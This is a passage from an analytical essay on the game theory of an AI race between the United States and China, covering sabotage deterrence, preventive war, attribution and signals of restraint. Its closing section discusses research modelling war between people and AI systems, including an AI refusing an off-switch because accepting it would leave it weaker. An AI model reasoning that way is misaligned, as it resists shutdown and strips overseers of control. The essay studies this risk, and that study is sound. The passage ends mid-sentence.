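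|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 2% | Yes (60 against 20) | No (28 against 40) |
| 60% | 60% | 2% | Yes (60 against 20) | Yes (46 against 40) |
| 80% | 40% | 2% | Yes (40 against 20) | Yes (52 against 40) |
| 80% | 60% | 7% | No (60 against 70) | Yes (100 against 40) |

A threat of sabotage that is too weak can be worse than none. If the rival is too unlikely to detect the leader's project or to sabotage it successfully, the leader races anyway and the rival attacks whatever it finds, so both the race and the sabotage happen.

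The risk of war depends on whether the leader would retaliate after being sabotaged. A leader that would lose 50 by accepting the sabotage and 1,000 by going to war should back down. If the rival were sure it would, *e* would be zero. The leader therefore has a reason to make retaliation look likely, by committing to it in advance or by giving up some control over events, as in brinkmanship. If it can persuade the rival that the risk of war is 7% instead of 2%, it can race without interference.

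### Can a rival see the race in time?

Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the United States and China cannot watch each other's AI projects well enough for MAIM to work. Chips and data centres are relatively easy to count, but progress also depends on algorithms, system designs and more efficient ways of learning from data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with R1, a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Work may also be spread over many laboratories. A spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably also steal its methods, so monitoring may accelerate the race.

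Arnold argues that a state may lose everything if it misses a rival's real bid for dominance, but may start a needless conflict if it mistakes harmless activity for one. In his hypothetical example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and plans sabotage, when China only wants to offer a national cloud computing service.

In the illustration, missed races lower *d*. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they lead the rival to attack a leader that holds back. Suppose the rival detects 80% of races and 60% of its attacks succeed, so that racing is worth 28 to the leader. If the rival also mistakenly attacks a restrained leader 10% of the time, with the same chance of success, the value of restraint falls from 40 to 34.6. At 30%, restraint is worth only 23.8, so the leader does better by racing. Deterrence fails once the false-alarm rate exceeds about 22%.

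Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. Abecassis fears it might take only days or weeks.

The disagreement about speed matters because a rival is less likely to notice a shorter recursion. Suppose the rival has a 20% chance of noticing a recursion in each month that it lasts, and a 60% chance of sabotaging it once noticed. The recursion then has to last about five months for the threat to deter racing. If it lasts one month, racing is worth 82. Better monitoring would shorten the time needed, but it can't help if the recursion ends before a government can decide what to do.

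Even a state with perfect information would have to decide how much progress is too much. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem, since a leader can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. If the leader takes twenty steps that each reduce the rival's payoff by 5, preventing one step is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 to the rival, while a 2% risk of war reduces its expected payoff by 20. A rival that judges each step separately concedes every time and loses 100 in total. It can avoid this only by recognising early what the steps add up to.

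Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable red line and that deterrence doesn't need precise ones. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. A state can also explain its limits in talks or use minor sabotage as a warning.

The comparison with cyberattacks is imperfect because no state has to come close to taking down a national power grid in its normal activities. But Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. If the companies automate their research gradually, they will approach the line in the course of normal work, and with a vague limit they will have little idea when to stop.

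### Can sabotage stop a project for long?

Detecting a rival's project is of little use if an attack wouldn't stop it. Wildeford and Delaney warn that cyberattacks alone may not stop AI development. A developer can rebuild a ruined data centre or continue training elsewhere, and a determined government could disperse its computing power or put it underground. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, is almost certain to devastate its target.

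The threat of sabotage is a weaker deterrent if the leader might recover from an attack. Suppose that after successful sabotage the leader has some chance of recovering and still winning, for a payoff of 50 instead of 100. With detection at 80% and success at 60%, the leader races if its chance of recovery is above 25%. At a 90% chance of recovery, it would race even if detection and success were certain. The rival also has less reason to attack, since sabotage may only postpone the rival's defeat.

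Hendrycks and Khoja stress that recovery and protection take time and money. A leader that has to bury its data centres or scatter its computers will make slower progress, even if nobody attacks. The comment defending the paper adds that a state could threaten to attack a large underground data centre while still under construction. It also counts stealing a rival's model as sabotage, because theft narrows the gap between the two rivals.

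A rival might also do lasting harm without damaging any equipment. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney (2025) suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in American systems during training, or merely claim to have done so. The American armed forces might then hesitate to rely on those systems for anything important, which would make the American advantage harder to use.

The threat will probably weaken over time. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that sabotaging large data centres cannot stop improvements in chips and algorithms. As these improvements accumulate, developers will need less computing power in one place to build a given system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that cyberattacks have rarely had severe, targeted effects, even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces. If AI helps developers find and repair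 flaws in their own defences, missiles could eventually be the only threat left.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will delay a destabilising project for some years, until states can agree on a system of verification. They do not claim that it would last for ever. The concentration of AI hardware makes this limited aim more plausible, but its success depends on states using the delay to reach an agreement.

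### Would a state dare to attack?

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, have made the most direct challenge to the threat's credibility. Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and he doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He adds that a state attacked after reaching superintelligence could use it to block the attack.

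The RAND team also objects that the threat may not give the leader a reason to stop. A state that gives up its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses the programme, just as it would if the sabotage succeeded. In the illustration, this lowers the value of restraint from 40 to −50. Racing then has a higher average payoff than restraint unless sabotage is certain to succeed, so no realistic threat can deter racing.

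Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the rival demands. A state that had to abandon all advanced AI might well think it had nothing left to lose. But Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter especially dangerous methods, above all recursion, and a state that avoided those could keep its commercial AI industry and continue its research more slowly. The probability of detection multiplied by the probability of success has to exceed only 0.2 if restraint is worth 70, but 0.6 if restraint is worth 10. A modest demand is therefore much easier to enforce, provided that the leader cannot reach dominance while complying with it.

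Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat would be useful even against a leader determined to race, because it would push the leader towards less risky methods and force it to spend resources on protection. If the leader refused talks and continued to fortify its project, others would also learn how aggressive its intentions were. These benefits come from slowing and identifying a racer, so they don't show that the threat would make it stop.

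A country considering sabotage must also consider how the victim would respond. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. A missile strike would be even more dangerous. Delaney says China's long-range missiles seem unable to deliver a conventional strike that the United States could recognise as non-nuclear.

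A leader could openly threaten to retaliate for sabotage. Baum and colleagues proposed in 2022 that credible threats to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Such threats would use deterrence to protect AI projects, whereas MAIM uses it to restrain them. The two policies conflict because the leader's threat raises *e*, and a high enough *e* deters the rival from sabotaging a race.

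Rehman and his colleagues fear that MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side searches the other's research for signs of danger and is likely to misread it. Arnold describes a similar spiral, a version of the reciprocal fear of surprise attack made worse by uncertainty about how close each side is to winning.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the fear comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They regard a bid for total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence. They also expect attitudes to change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

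This is a fair answer to critics who compare MAIM with a peaceful world. A government that expected a rival to gain total power would consider sabotage even without a doctrine. But a doctrine could still make matters worse by encouraging governments to prepare attacks and to expect them. Judging MAIM means comparing the risk of war with the doctrine to the risk without it, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either. Other disputes could affect both risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, and Delaney thinks that attacks on American data centres would seem less extreme if that war had already begun.

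### Blaming the wrong country

A leader may not know who sabotaged its project. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, studied the general problem with cyberattacks in mind. In their model, several potential attackers each decide whether to strike a defender. The defender sees an unreliable clue about who attacked and wants to retaliate only against the attacker.

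The attackers affect each other even if they never communicate. Suppose country B attacks three times a year and country C once. Before looking at any clues, the defender should think there is a 25% chance that C was behind a given attack. If B increases its attacks to nine a year, the chance falls to 10%. C now runs less risk of being blamed, so it has a reason to attack more often too. Alexander Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always retaliated against Russia and China, North Korea and Iran would be free to attack.

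Getting better at identifying attackers doesn't always improve deterrence. Suppose the defender retaliates against B when it is at least 60% sure of B's guilt. If B commits 60% of attacks and they all look the same, the defender retaliates against B every time. Suppose a new method then sorts the attacks into two equal groups, one in which B is 90% likely to be guilty and one in which B is 30% likely to be guilty. The defender doesn't retaliate against B in the second group, so a quarter of B's attacks go unpunished. Slides on the model from the research firm NSI (2019) make the same general point. They also recommend aiming retaliation at the adversaries who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive.

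Baliga and his co-authors found that a defender does better if it can commit in advance to a plan for retaliation, but the best plan does not always mean retaliating more after every clue. A defender can also signal its ability to retaliate. In the model in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022), the attacker can't verify this signal, but it still deters the attack in some equilibria.

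These models concern the victim's threat to retaliate, while MAIM depends on the attacker's threat to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore say that MAIM does not need attribution. A leader that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason to hold back, even if it will never know who sabotaged it. Anonymity may strengthen the threat, because a rival that can hide has less reason to fear starting a war.

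But their reply is hard to reconcile with another part of their plan. They want early, limited sabotage to warn the leader that worse will follow if it continues. A saboteur that stays hidden can't make its demand to stop understood, because the leader might take an unexplained failure in a training run for an accident or blame the wrong country. The leader also can't negotiate with an attacker it can't identify.

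A state that expects to be falsely blamed for sabotage also has less reason to refrain from it. Suppose sabotage would bring a 7% risk of war, which is enough to deter the rival in the illustration. If the leader might blame the rival for someone else's attack, the rival already faces, say, a 3% risk when it does nothing. Sabotage then adds only 4 percentage points, or 40 in expected losses, which is less than the 60 the rival expects to gain. One country's secret attack could therefore lead another to attack openly.

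### How likely is MAIM to slow the United States?

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has put numbers on the main steps. The views are his own. He takes the United States as leader and China as the potential saboteur, and asks whether three things will happen:

| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China believes that a US monopoly on superintelligence would end its regime or its status as a great power | About 70% |
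| If so, Chinese attacks set American AI back by half a year or more | About 60% |
| If so, Washington gives way to avoid a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. Raising each by 10 percentage points would give 39%, and lowering each by 10 points would give 15%. The estimates are personal judgements, useful mainly for showing where people disagree. For example, China might not believe that superintelligence is close. Delaney thinks influential people there are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to it. China might also expect to catch up quickly by stealing an American model.

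Supporters of deterrence would most like the United States to expect attacks and decide not to race, so that China never needs to launch them. Delaney notes that the United States might react this way, but the steps he multiplies leave this case out, because the middle one requires actual attacks that cause a delay. His 25% may therefore understate the chance that threats slow the race. It does not measure whether slowing the race would be good.

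China's view of its own nuclear weapons also affects the first probability. One reason for doubt that Delaney lists is that even a superintelligence might struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. If China expected its deterrent to survive, it would expect to lose less by conceding. In the illustration, a rival facing a 2% risk of war sabotages the project only if it would lose more than about 33 by conceding.

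### When both sides sabotage each other anyway

MAIM assumes that a state attacks only if its rival crosses a line. Rivals might instead sabotage each other all the time. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the United States and China as players in a series of games. The first is a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Economic growth would be highest if both countries cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is for both to adopt a policy of sabotage.

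Sabotage cannot deter a developer from racing if it happens whether or not the developer races. If the rival in the illustration attacked a restrained leader as often as a racing one, restraint would be worth about −3 to the leader and racing 28. MAIM therefore needs each side to refrain from sabotaging a restrained rival, as well as from racing.

Root then adds repeated play, the option of striking first, and powerful new weapons made possible by AGI. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Abraham and her co-authors found the opposite for repeated play. One possible reason is that an early advantage can make later punishment impossible.

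Root's last model includes dangers that accumulate and affect both countries, such as misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of dangerous AI. These dangers could create the conditions for the countries to cooperate against proliferation.

A simple example, separate from Root's model, shows how shared danger could have this effect. Suppose two states get 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 8 and the other gets 1. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Now suppose sabotage drives projects into secrecy and haste, so that each state's policy of sabotage costs both states a further 3:

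| | B cooperates | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 6, 6 | −2, 5 |
| **A sabotages** | 5, −2 | −3, −3 |

Cooperating is now each state's best choice whatever the other does, because each can reduce the danger by its own restraint. If both lost 6 regardless of what they did, each would still prefer to sabotage, just as the size of the disaster doesn't affect the players' choices in Tan's race.

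### Is a slower race worth the threat?

Even if MAIM worked, it might not be the best policy. Delaney compares three possible futures: a nuclear war that grows out of sabotage, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that China does not resist. Which one someone prefers depends on how bad they think a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help to make AI safe, and how they feel about a future shared with China. Suppose sabotage threats would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 15% but raise the chance of nuclear war from 2% to 4%. If these were the only two dangers, the threats would be worth making for anyone who thought the AI catastrophe more than 40% as bad as the war.

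Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether a race or a deterrence regime would carry the higher risk of nuclear escalation. They think carefully designed deterrence might allow time for better safety measures, especially if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's dominance was close. But the leaders on both sides have to understand the danger and expect others to act on it, and one important person who doesn't understand this could be enough to start a war.

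If states spent a long time threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, they would want AI systems that could watch their rivals, stop them from racing ahead and resist pressure from them. This would give developers a reason to build systems that seek power, which safety researchers particularly want to avoid. Threats meant to provide time for safety research could therefore make AI systems less safe.

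The two philosophers' case against racing also shows where a small amount of deterrence might matter. They first give a state a payoff of 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, partly because rivals might steal or sabotage the leader's work, and the payoff when both race to 1. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant. But racing still does as well as restraint if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would race. If a slightly stronger threat of sabotage lowered the payoff for racing alone to 2.7, a state would hold back as long as it thought the chance of its rival racing was below about 23%. The philosophers intend their numbers only as a ranking, but that ranking includes the tie between racing alone and mutual restraint.

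### Protection instead of threats

Several RAND researchers would rather make AI projects hard to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Their priority is to avoid disaster however the race unfolds and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it. The strategy is inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

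Mazarr proposes a similar strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind, and protect its infrastructure and society against AI-enabled attacks. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, with no single moment when one country could seize control. If he is right, a rival loses little by tolerating any one advance, and sabotage is rarely worth the risk of war.

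In the illustration, better protection might lower the chance of successful sabotage from 60% to 15%. With a 2% risk of war, the rival's expected gain from an attack would then be 15 and its expected loss 20, so it would leave the project alone. But the leader would also be free to race, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a hidden, heavily fortified race would create panic. Protection is therefore the better policy if progress is gradual and neither side can gain a decisive lead. If a recursion could produce such a lead within months, protection would remove one of the few ways to stop it.

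Reassurance has a similar effect. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them ("trampling"). The options include diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern AI systems, and hardware that prevents systems from having certain capabilities. A rival that believed these assurances would expect to lose less by conceding and would be less likely to attack. Delaney doubts that any promise made before the United States gained a decisive advantage could bind it afterwards. Even a convincing promise would not reduce the danger of the leader losing control of its own system, which is one of the two reasons Hendrycks and his co-authors gave for sabotage.

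## Striking before a rival becomes too strong

A state with no reason to fear an attack today may still start a war because it expects to be much weaker later. Political scientists call this a preventive attack. They distinguish it from a pre-emptive attack, in which a state tries to strike just before its rival does, as in a mutual destruction game. Sabotaging a rival's AI project would be a small-scale preventive attack. Whether the same motive could lead to a full war depends on what the two sides could offer each other instead of fighting.

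### Why rational states fight at all

War wastes lives and money, so two states that both know roughly how a war would end should do better by agreeing to that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what could stop rational leaders from finding such a deal.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A has a 70% chance of winning a war, which would inflict losses of 0.1 on A and 0.2 on B whoever wins. Fighting is worth 0.6 to A and 0.1 to B, so both would rather accept any division that gives A between 0.6 and 0.9 than fight. The width of that range, 0.3, is the sum of these losses.

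Fearon found two convincing reasons why a deal might still fail. One is private information. B may know things about its own forces that A doesn't, and may put its chance of winning at 65% instead of 30%. B then insists on at least 0.45 and A on at least 0.6, so no division satisfies both. More generally, no deal is possible if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 plus the total cost of war. They can't resolve the disagreement by telling each other what they know, because each gains by exaggerating its strength.

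The other reason is that the two sides may be unable to make binding promises. A deal that both prefer to war is useless if one side will have the power and the motive to break it. Fearon also considered prizes that nobody can divide, such as a holy site, but found this explanation weaker because states can usually compensate each other in other ways.

Powell (2006) showed that the same commitment problem can cause preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks, and fights over things that would make their owner stronger in the next dispute. His example of the last is the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis.

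### The condition for a preventive attack

In a simple version of the problem, two states divide a prize that yields 1 every year, and one of the states is declining. That state gives this year a weight of 1 − *d* and all later years together a weight of *d*, so if *d* is 0.9, this year counts for a tenth of the total.

If the declining state fights now, it wins the whole prize for good with probability *p*(now). The war costs it *c*, measured as a share of the prize's total value. Fighting is therefore worth *p*(now) − *c*.

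If it waits, the rising state can offer it everything this year, which is worth 1 − *d*. From next year on, the declining state can insist only on what a war would bring it then, which is *p*(later) − *c*, or nothing if that is negative. It attacks if

*p*(now) − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d* × max(0, *p*(later) − *c*)

Suppose *d* is 0.9 and the declining state's chance of winning falls from 50% now to 5% next year. Waiting is worth at most 0.1 of the prize to it, unless war would do so little damage that even a 5% chance of winning is worth fighting for. The declining state therefore attacks if the damage it would suffer from war is worth less than 0.4 of the prize. To avoid this, the rising state would willingly promise it half the prize for ever, but nothing would make the rising state keep that promise once it was strong enough to break it.

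The same formula shows how large the shift has to be, and how sure of it the declining state has to be:

| Cost of war to the declining state | It attacks if its chance of winning will fall from 50% to below | It attacks over an expected fall to 5% if it is more confident than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 44% |
| 0.4 or more | Never attacks | Never attacks |

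A fall of about ten points in a state's chance of winning within a year is enough to cause a war, but a much larger fall need not cause one if it is gradual. At a cost of 0.2, a state whose chance of winning drops by five points a year for nine years never attacks, because the rising state can compensate it each year for that year's loss. At the start of the decline, the rising state can compensate for a drop of at most about eight points a year.

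Patience makes an attack more likely. If *d* were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the prize for this year alone would be worth 0.5, and the declining state would accept it instead of attacking. In this model, a government that cares mostly about the country's long-term survival is therefore more likely to attack than one that thinks only about the next election.

The motive to strike early disappears if something guarantees the declining state a large enough share of the prize later. When war costs 0.2, that share is about 22%.

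### How much of a shift could AI bring?

A nuclear arsenal might provide such a guarantee. In an essay for the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that getting to AGI first would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival, and so would not justify a panicked race or a preventive attack.

Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it would have needed a strong ally to resist a determined great power. Now the United States can't invade it, despite having thousands more warheads, and the enormous economic growth that AGI might bring wouldn't change that. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where size and strength decide the result. Conflict between nuclear powers is more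 like an auction, in which each side bids by running a risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more.

He complains that much of the debate resembles Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. If AGI can do anything that physics allows, no defence against it is worth discussing. He therefore looks for things that even a superintelligence could not do. For example, it could not predict the direction of an attack if a general chose the direction by tossing a coin in private. A strike to disarm a nuclear power would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, so no computer could reliably estimate its chance of success.

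The threatened country could also adapt. If AGI made submarines easy to detect at sea, the United States, Russia and China could hide their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, respectively. A state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities. New weapons need factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree, which would give a rival time to respond.

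In the formula, nuclear weapons increase the losses from attacking a rival that has them, and they guarantee a declining state that has them a share of the prize. If a declining state now had a 50% chance of winning and its arsenal guaranteed it 30% of the prize, it would attack only if its losses from war were less than 0.13. Losses in a nuclear war would almost certainly be greater than that.

The guarantee has limits, some of which Fearon points out. It covers a state's survival and other vital interests, but the first country to use AGI on the battlefield might still seize territory that matters less to its rival. States without nuclear weapons don't have the guarantee. A nuclear arsenal would also be little protection for a government that fears its rival will lose control of a superintelligence. Fearon's essay doesn't address this fear because, he says, he has no considered view on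 AI systems that act on their own.

### Would the rival see it coming?

A state attacks because of the shift in power it expects, which may be quite different from the one that occurs. In the same RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than how fast it is approaching. Even if a disarming strike is technically impossible, a government has a reason to act if it thinks its rival will soon be capable of one.

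Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops a framework of the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and applies it to AGI. It considers the temptations to secure the advantages of AGI for oneself and to deny them to a rival. Mueller cites it for the point that a country that already has AGI might also attack, to stop others from catching up. The newsletter Import AI summarised its conclusion as being that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because leaders who understand what AI might do can prepare for it but are also more likely to see a rival's project as a reason for war.

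Today's leaders may not believe in superintelligence strongly enough to fight over it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall and two co-authors expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a preventive attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

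A government can observe a rival's AI project more easily than it can predict what the project will lead to. Delaney expects Chinese spies to follow American AI projects closely, because the developers' security is too weak to keep them out. Rendall and his co-authors stress that nobody can count AI capabilities like planes or missiles, and that tests of them are imprecise. Two governments could study the same project and disagree about whether it threatened the balance of power.

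The table above suggests how such doubts affect the decision to attack. If war would do a state damage worth 0.2 of the prize, the state has reason to attack once it sees a 26% chance that its position will collapse. If the damage would be 0.35, that chance must reach 63%. Secrecy is therefore a poor defence when war would do little damage, because suspicion is enough to start one. Leaders of nuclear powers would have to be nearly certain before attacking each other, and by then it might be too late.

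China might also not want to stop an American project. Mueller suggests that it could let the Americans get to AGI first, copy their methods and try to make better use of the technology. A country with that plan would want to spy on its rival's laboratories rather than bomb them.

### Does a faster race make war less likely?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the greatest danger comes before AGI, during a long period in which nobody knows what anyone else can do. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Moving quickly and openly to AGI would shorten the equivalent period of uncertainty.

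Kreps also thinks AGI itself could prevent misunderstandings. She imagines governments and companies running simulations that forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. They would keep their own systems but agree on common methods for testing them. Even if rivals still distrusted each other, they might agree on what a given move would lead to.

This would help with the first of Fearon's two causes of war, private information. If A and B agreed that A had a 70% chance of winning, they could find a division that suited both. But it would not help with the second cause, and might make it worse. If a simulation convinced both sides that one of them would be helpless within a year, that side would have a clear reason to attack before then.

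A faster race also gives a rising state less time to compensate its rival. A fall from 50% to 5% leaves room for a bargain each year if it takes nine years, but not if it takes one. Kreps's argument is therefore strongest if AGI would change the balance of power only modestly, because misjudgement is then the main danger. If AGI would bring a decisive advantage, a fast race is more dangerous than a slow one, however open it is.

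States may not be open with each other. Kreps assumes that governments could observe test results, computing power and other signs of progress, but she accepts that this creates a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides loses an advantage. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that fast competition already leads companies to neglect safety. By 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held back a finished model for many months. He predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people, while Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If Brundage's timing is more accurate, the ambiguous period will be short even if no one deliberately speeds up development.

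### How a leader could show restraint

A declining state has less reason to attack if it trusts the rising one. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest modelled how the United States might earn that trust. In their game, state A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and state B has to decide whether to attack first.

A is one of two types. A restrained A gains nothing by using its advantage to crush B, while an aggressive A does. Only A knows its own type. The game has three moves:

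1. A sends a signal of a certain cost.
2. B sees the signal and either attacks, which ends the game, or waits.
3. If B waited, A gains its advantage and either exploits it or holds back.

Suppose each side loses 20 in a war. If A exploits its advantage, B loses 100 and an aggressive A gains 50. If A holds back, both get 0. With no signal, B attacks if it thinks A is more than 20% likely to be aggressive.

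Patell and Guest compare four kinds of signal, which differ in when A has to pay:

| Signal | When A pays | Example | Can it prevent the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it exploits its advantage | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break | Yes, if breaking it costs at least 50 |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a military base abroad | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Running that base | No |
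| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it holds back | A deposit held by a third party | Yes, if the deposit is worth at least 50 |

Sunk costs can't show that A is restrained, because an aggressive A would accept larger ones. A restrained A would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid a war. An aggressive A would accept up to 70, because it would avoid the war and also gain 50 by dominating B afterwards. Any sunk cost large enough to discourage the aggressive type would therefore discourage the restrained type too. Costly gestures are a useful sign of resolve in most models of threats, but here they aren't evidence of good intentions. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

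Tying hands and reducible costs work differently. If A would lose at least 50 by exploiting its advantage, neither type of A will exploit it. Both types send the signal, so B doesn't learn which type it faces, but it no longer needs to know. An A that keeps its word also loses nothing by sending the signal, except the use of any deposit in the meantime.

A signal can separate the two types only if, oddly, an aggressive A fears leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because others might catch up, more than it fears a war now. With these numbers, it would have to lose at least 20 by holding back, and the penalty for breaking its word would have to be at least 70. It would then refuse to send the signal, and B would attack it. So the most informative signal leads to war whenever A is aggressive, whereas a penalty that binds both types prevents war.

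Penalties large enough to work are hard to find. A state that dominates the world has little need of its reputation, and voters might not punish leaders for breaking a promise to an enemy. A sum that looks enormous today could also be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. If dominance came to be worth 500 to an aggressive A, a penalty of 50 would not restrain it.

Governments also change, and Patell and Guest show that B attacks if the chance of a restrained A turning aggressive before it gains its advantage is above 20%. This is a serious problem if B is relying on A's character. It matters less if A faces a penalty of at least 50, which would still restrain A after the change unless the new leaders valued dominance more highly than the old ones had expected.

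One proposal is for the United States to house a large number of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control. American developers could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. Because the United States could use the chips throughout, nobody would have to decide when to return them. A dominant United States might still take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike its victim and the host at the same time.

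A more speculative idea is the active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Its owner might fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might try to hide a real one to keep it locked. A weapon that shuts down when it crosses a border would be easier to trust, because it only has to detect its own location. Patell and Guest also describe systems that would automatically disable important American assets after an American first strike. They compare these to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them.

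They don't expect the United States to accept such drastic measures now, and they doubt whether it should. But their model describes the hardest case, in which B is sure that A will gain a decisive advantage. B may actually doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, and that the United States would want to use it. If B gives each of these a 60% chance, the chance of all three is about 22%, just above the level at which B attacks. Persuading B to lower any one of them to 50% would reduce the combined chance to 18%, so modest reassurance could prevent a war.

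### War between people and AI systems

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* also applies the two causes of war to a conflict between people and AI. As in his paper with Salib, the AI systems have goals that conflict with people's and are roughly as powerful as humanity. They would not need a government of their own to go to war, since they could fight a civil war or a guerrilla campaign inside existing countries.

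Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of military victory, and there have been no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Chemical and biological weapons might have no effect on machines. AI systems might also analyse the same evidence differently from people.

People may also be overconfident. Those who assume that AI will always be docile in effect put their own chance of victory at 100%. If a war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, they expect to gain the other four fifths by fighting, so they will concede at most one fifth. An AI system that puts its own chance of winning above 25% will refuse that offer, because it expects to gain more than a fifth by fighting.

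Goldstein also worries about shifts in power, because AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes acquire new abilities suddenly, and may eventually improve themselves. He cites Fearon's 1996 argument that rational rivals may be able to bargain through a continuous shift in power, which makes sudden jumps especially dangerous. Under the formula, people with a 90% chance of winning now and a 10% chance next year have a reason to attack unless their losses from war would equal at least 0.8 of the prize's value.

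However, people can limit their rival's growth, which most declining states cannot do, because people supply the chips and electricity that make AI systems stronger. Goldstein proposes capping improvements in capability. In the formula, with *d* at 0.9 and a war cost of 0.2, people who start with a 90% chance of winning can accept a decline of about three percentage points a year. The cap would therefore have to be strict at first but could be looser later. It would also have to hold in every country with a powerful AI project, which a race between states makes harder.

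Some bargains would shift the balance of power. Suppose an AI system has a 50% chance of winning a war, and people ask it to accept an off-switch in return for a share of resources. Once the switch is in place, its chance of winning falls to 5%, and people could take the resources back. The system is in the same position as the declining state in the first example, and it would rather fight than agree if its losses from war were less than 0.4. Goldstein sees the same problem with any deal over whether AI systems may improve themselves, because even a partial right to self-improvement would shift some power. He compares these disputes to the one over the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would have gained a decisive advantage.

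If a war did begin, the two sides might struggle to limit it. Goldstein models this as an assurance game:

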